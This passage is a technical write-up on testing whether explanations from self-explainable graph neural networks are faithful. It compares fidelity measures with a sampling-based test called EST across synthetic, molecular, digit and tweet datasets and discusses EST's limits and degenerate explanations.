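Robust Fid- removes only edges, so it finds no change in a model that counts nodes, even if the model relies on every red and blue node in the graph. Fid- removes nodes, but it tests only one altered graph. Red and blue are tied in that graph, and a tie belongs to the same class as the original. Fid+ is misleading because the classifier needs the green node for its code, so removing that node always disrupts the output and the test counts it as necessary. A user who required good scores on both Fid- and Fid+ would still accept this explanation.

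EST keeps the explanation and considers every graph between it and the full input:

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, so a lower score is better. The altered graph $G'$ may lack nodes, edges or both. The explanation on its own is one of these graphs, so a complete search includes the Fid- test and every graph that robust Fid- could produce. EST also takes the largest change instead of the average, so one revealing graph is enough to give a high score, however many uninformative ones the evaluator tries.

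A complete search is rarely possible, so Azzolin and colleagues sample altered graphs. To make one, they drop each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then do the same with the remaining edges.

### Explanations that ought to fail

Earlier studies mostly judged fidelity scores by whether they agreed with annotated answers or ranked randomly damaged explanations correctly. Azzolin and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to reject explanations that were certainly wrong, by planting explanations unrelated to the task in otherwise accurate models. They used the red-blue task, the 4,337-molecule MUTAG dataset, handwritten digits converted into graphs, and tweets converted into graphs of words.

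They compared the tests by counting rejections. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any of the altered graphs changes the prediction, and a necessity test rejects it if any of them leaves the prediction the same. Tests that sample could try 50 altered graphs per input. An ideal test would reject all the planted explanations:

| Dataset | Model | Fid- | Fid+ | Robust Fid- | Swapped complement | EST |
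|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red-blue | SMGNN | 12% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Red-blue | GSAT | 12% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 49% |
| Tweets | SMGNN | 8% | 44% | 4% | 14% | 54% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 59% | 5% | 72% | 99% | 96% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 21% | 5% | 70% | 99% | 94% |
| MUTAG | DIR | 70% | 4% | 75% | 99% | 97% |

EST had the highest or nearly the highest rejection rate for every dataset and model. On the digits, EST and robust Fid- both rejected almost everything, so that dataset doesn't distinguish them.

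A test could also score highly here by rejecting all explanations, good or bad. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues ran the sufficiency tests on explanations that contained everything relevant, such as all the red nodes in a graph where red nodes were in the majority. EST rejected about 1% of these on the red-blue task and between 1% and 7% on the digits. The test that swaps the complement for one from another graph rejected 76% to 93% on the red-blue task, and they conclude that it is too aggressive. But the new complement can add more blue nodes than there are red nodes in the explanation, and then the correct answer changes. That counts against the explanation only if it was supposed to hold for any graph containing it, not just the original one.

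They couldn't run the same check on MUTAG, because nobody knows every feature a model could use there. So EST's 94% to 97% on the planted explanations is harder to interpret, since part of it could come from altered molecules that were out of distribution.

Another of their experiments shows that an explanation can look plausible without being faithful to the model. They coloured two corners of each digit image according to its class, and studied models whose explanations marked the digit, as people would expect. The models were almost 100% accurate, but their accuracy fell to 0.1% and 3.4% when the corners had the colours of another class. Robust Fid- rejected none of the first model's explanations and 16% of the second's. EST rejected 51% and 54%, although plain Fid- did nearly as well, at 51% and 45%.

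### What EST can get wrong

About half of the bad explanations on the red-blue task still passed, since only 48% were rejected. This is probably due in large part to the sampling, because keeping each node with probability one half usually preserves a large majority. In a graph with 80 red nodes and 30 blue, a typical sample keeps about 40 red and 15 blue, and the chance that blue comes out ahead is less than one in a million. In a graph with 55 red and 50 blue, the chance is about 28%, so 50 samples will almost certainly expose a bad explanation. A complete search would catch the first case too, since it would include a graph with one blue node and no red ones.

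Using more samples helps to a limited extent. For GSAT on the red-blue task, it raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other tests either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%. Passing EST with few samples is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is sufficient.

EST can also reject a faithful explanation. Because it takes the maximum, a single unfamiliar graph that confuses the model is enough to cause this. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather flag a good explanation than let a deceptive one through, and an auditor without access to the model or its training data can't tell confusion from real dependence. An evaluator comparing two reasonable explanations may prefer a different trade-off.

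A rejection of this kind can also come from a realistic graph. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, found that 14% of the molecules in MUTAG are subgraphs of another molecule with a different label. Suppose a harmless molecule contains a complete mutagenic one, and its explanation marks only atoms inside the mutagenic part. EST could then find an altered graph that is a real molecule from the dataset, and an accurate model would change its prediction on that graph.

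Weinbauer and colleagues use a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which *every* graph that contains the explanation must get the same prediction. If the model labels both molecules in such a pair correctly, no explanation for the smaller one can meet this standard. Even the whole molecule fails, because the larger one contains it and gets a different prediction. EST avoids this problem because it only tests parts of the input graph, but like Fid-, it always gives the whole graph a perfect score.

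The same weakness keeps EST from detecting padding. If an explanation contains everything the model needs, adding irrelevant nodes leaves fewer altered graphs to try and can only lower the score. Padding is a problem in self-explainable models. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show that models trained with different random seeds explain the same predictions differently, and they attribute this to weak pressure to keep explanations small. A developer can increase the pressure, but that makes the model more likely to give a single green node as its explanation.

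### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained models in the usual way, without planting anything, using settings that encouraged small explanations. Several models still produced degenerate ones. The last column below describes explanations from individual runs that they examined, and the percentages are averages over several runs:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid- | What the explanations marked |
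|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Red-blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | green and violet nodes |
| Red-blue | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | 12.0% | one red or one blue node |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | the digit and some background |
| Tweets | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | punctuation and common words |
| Tweets | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | emotional words |
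| Tweets | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | the whole tweet |

The averages hide some large differences between runs. In one SMGNN run on the red-blue task, the model marked the green and violet nodes whenever there was no blue majority. EST rejected 99% of those explanations, while Fid- rejected none. The proof doesn't cover DIR, which always keeps a fixed share of the nodes. When Azzolin and colleagues reduced that share to 1% on the red-blue task and 10% on the tweets, DIR's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on each, and in one red-blue run it marked the violet node for every graph without a blue majority.

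GSAT's explanations on the red-blue task look more reasonable, since they at least mark a node of the majority colour. But a single red node doesn't show that the model compares the number of red nodes with the number of blue ones, and a user might conclude that any red node would produce the same prediction.

Among the models with low rejection rates, GSAT on the digits and SMGNN on the tweets seem to have avoided the failure, because their explanations contained features that could plausibly support the prediction and removing other parts rarely changed it. GSAT on the tweets had the best possible result on both tests, but only because it gave nearly every word a score close to 1, so its explanation was the entire tweet.

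The MUTAG results are the least clear. EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations and 75.2% of SMGNN's, while Fid- rejected 50.7% and 61.9%, respectively. The explanations often marked individual carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen atoms, which on their own reveal little about mutagenicity. Azzolin and colleagues take the agreement between the tests as a sign that these explanations are unfaithful, but admit that nobody can confirm this by looking at the molecules.
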